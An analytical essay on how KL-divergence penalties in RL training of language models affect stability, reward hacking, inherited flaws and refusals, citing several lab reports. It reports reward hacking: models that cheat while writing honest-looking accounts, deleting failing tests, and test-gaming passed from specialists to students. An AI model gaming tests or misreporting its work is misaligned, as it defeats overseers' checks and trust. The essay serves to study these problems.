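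Developers report different results on whether training is stable without a KL penalty. The MiMo and Olmo 3 teams found no harm from removing it, whereas Shah and colleagues found training without one less stable than training with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. These findings are compatible because the runs used different models, rewards and limits on each update. MiMo's developers, for instance, used only maths and code problems, and discarded prompts on which every response passed or every response failed. They also removed proof and multiple-choice questions from the maths set to reduce reward hacking. Their success without a penalty is therefore weak evidence about training on a reward that is easier to game.

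### Closeness to a known good model

A broader argument for staying near the reference is that language models misbehave less than the game-playing agents of the 2010s because training keeps them close to a model whose behaviour is already acceptable. Those agents usually began with random behaviour and often found ways of scoring that their designers had not intended. A language model begins by imitating people. If RL changes it only slightly, it will hardly ever sample a bizarre plan that no person would write, so the reward will rarely reinforce one.

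The KL divergence measures how unusual the text is, regardless of how bad its consequences are. Suppose β is 0.001 and a policy can earn 1 unit of reward dishonestly in two ways. In the first, it writes 500 tokens of gibberish that happen to fool the grader, at 5 nats per token. The total is 2,500 nats, so the penalty is 2.5 units, more than the reward it earns. In the second, it makes one unusual decision, which the reference model makes once in 1,000 times, and then writes 500 ordinary tokens that follow naturally from it. That adds only 6.9 nats, so the penalty is 0.007 units, which barely discourages the hack.

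UK AISI's experiments support this reply, since models trained with a KL penalty wrote reasonable-looking accounts of honest work and then cheated. The problem may be worse for agents, because a small change in wording can change what they do. For example, a command that deletes a failing test may differ only slightly from one that runs it.

The argument also attributes to the penalty some effects that come from other parts of training. Kimi K3 and GLM-5 started from pretrained models too, and were trained without a reference penalty. In a public GRPO run on OLMo 2 7B that Lambert describes, also without a KL penalty (β = 0), the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Pretraining on human text and learning from the model's own samples probably explain much of why a model stays close to its starting point. The penalty is more likely to matter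 when these are not enough to keep the model close, for instance in very long runs or when the reward has large errors.

### KL divergence in the final stage

Zhipu AI and DeepSeek also use KL divergence after RL. *GLM-5* reports that training for one objective after another gradually eroded earlier skills. The last stage therefore trains the model towards the final checkpoints of previous stages, on prompts from those stages. The policy writes a response, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the policy's. This works like an ordinary reverse-KL penalty, but with no task reward to counteract it.

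*DeepSeek-V4* goes further. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then combines them by minimising

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ its weight. The team calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary, because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

This stage has no task reward, so the optimum for a student with a single teacher is to copy it, including its flaws. If a coding specialist games its tests in 30% of responses, a student that learns coding only from that specialist should end up gaming them in 30% too. The formula as written adds up all the teachers, so cleaner specialists would dilute the flaw. But the student is meant to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to each task, which would limit the dilution. In GLM-5's case, a flaw that a later stage removed could return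 if an earlier checkpoint still had it and the training prompts brought it out. These are predictions, since neither report's account of this stage includes a test for inherited flaws. They do imply that a model trained without a penalty during RL may still be pulled towards an older model.

### Faults in less than 1% of outputs

Of these recipes, "pathology RL" in *GLM-4.5* comes closest to addressing persistence. Near the end of training, the model still sometimes mixed languages, repeated itself or made formatting mistakes, often in less than 1% of outputs. Penalising these faults during general RL worked but was inefficient, because so few samples contained them. The team therefore trained on prompts that were very likely to trigger them.

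Choosing prompts that elicit a fault more often helps because more groups then contain both faulty and fault-free responses. With groups of eight, raising the fault's rate from 1% to 30% raises the share of these mixed groups from 8% to 94%. By the formula from Che and colleagues, learning would also start about 21 times faster. Lowering β cannot achieve this, because β has no effect on how often the policy samples the fault.

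The team reports that the method further lowered the remaining error rates, but doesn't give the rates before and after. It is also unclear whether the faults persisted from the starting model or were introduced by earlier RL.

### Palmyra x6 and the base model's refusals

Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) discuss more directly how a KL penalty affects safety in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*. The company Writer made Palmyra x6 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an open 744-billion-parameter model, on a small set of tool-use examples, using supervised training rather than RL. The loss included a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of GLM-5.2, estimated with k3 and given a weight of 0.1. The penalty was calculated on the example text instead of on the model's own responses.

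Du and colleagues expected this anchor to limit changes in refusals as well as in general ability, and they state that they had not verified the idea rigorously. They do, however, go on to test it with FORTRESS, a benchmark of 500 adversarial requests, each paired with a harmless one. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Model | Safety on adversarial requests | Helpfulness on harmless requests |
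|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 97.2 |
| Palmyra x6, no system message | 55.4 | 97.4 |
| Palmyra x6, with system message | 67.0 | 96.4 |

Without a system message, the fine-tuned model behaved almost like its base, and was if anything slightly less safe. This is consistent with the KL penalty having preserved the base model's refusals, but doesn't show that it did. Training was a single pass over few examples at a low learning rate, which might have left refusals intact even without the penalty. Writer had trained versions without the penalty while developing the recipe, and testing one of those on FORTRESS would have helped show whether the penalty mattered. The improvement with the system message came from the added instructions, so it isn't evidence for the penalty either.

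The training tasks included work such as financial research and data analysis, so the code would seldom have calculated the penalty on a harmful request. Any protection of refusals had to come indirectly, through weights that harmless and harmful requests share. Since the base model scored only 58.4, an effective penalty would also preserve many unsafe responses. Making Palmyra x6 safer than GLM-5.2 would require something to counteract the penalty.

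### Why the reports cannot settle the question

Production recipes change many things at once, which makes the effect of the KL penalty hard to isolate. *DAPO* lists the gains from five techniques that together raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 50%, but removing the KL penalty is not one of them, so the effect of removing it is unknown. Comparisons between companies have the same problem because their models also differ in data, size and reward. Differences between DeepSeek's models, which were trained with the penalty, and Kimi's, which were trained without it, therefore can't be confidently attributed to the penalty.

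Developers also mostly measure what they are trying to improve. Accuracy on maths and coding can show that a KL penalty slows learning, but not whether flattery fell from 20% to 5% or stayed at 20%.

Developers often keep even the basic settings of the KL penalty secret. The DAPO team complained in March 2025 that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's original account of R1 both concealed key details. DeepSeek has since published its penalty coefficient, β, and how often it reset the reference model. OpenAI described its penalty for InstructGPT in 2022, but that doesn't show what it uses for its current models. Outsiders can't infer the settings from a closed model's behaviour, because a flaw can persist with or without a penalty.
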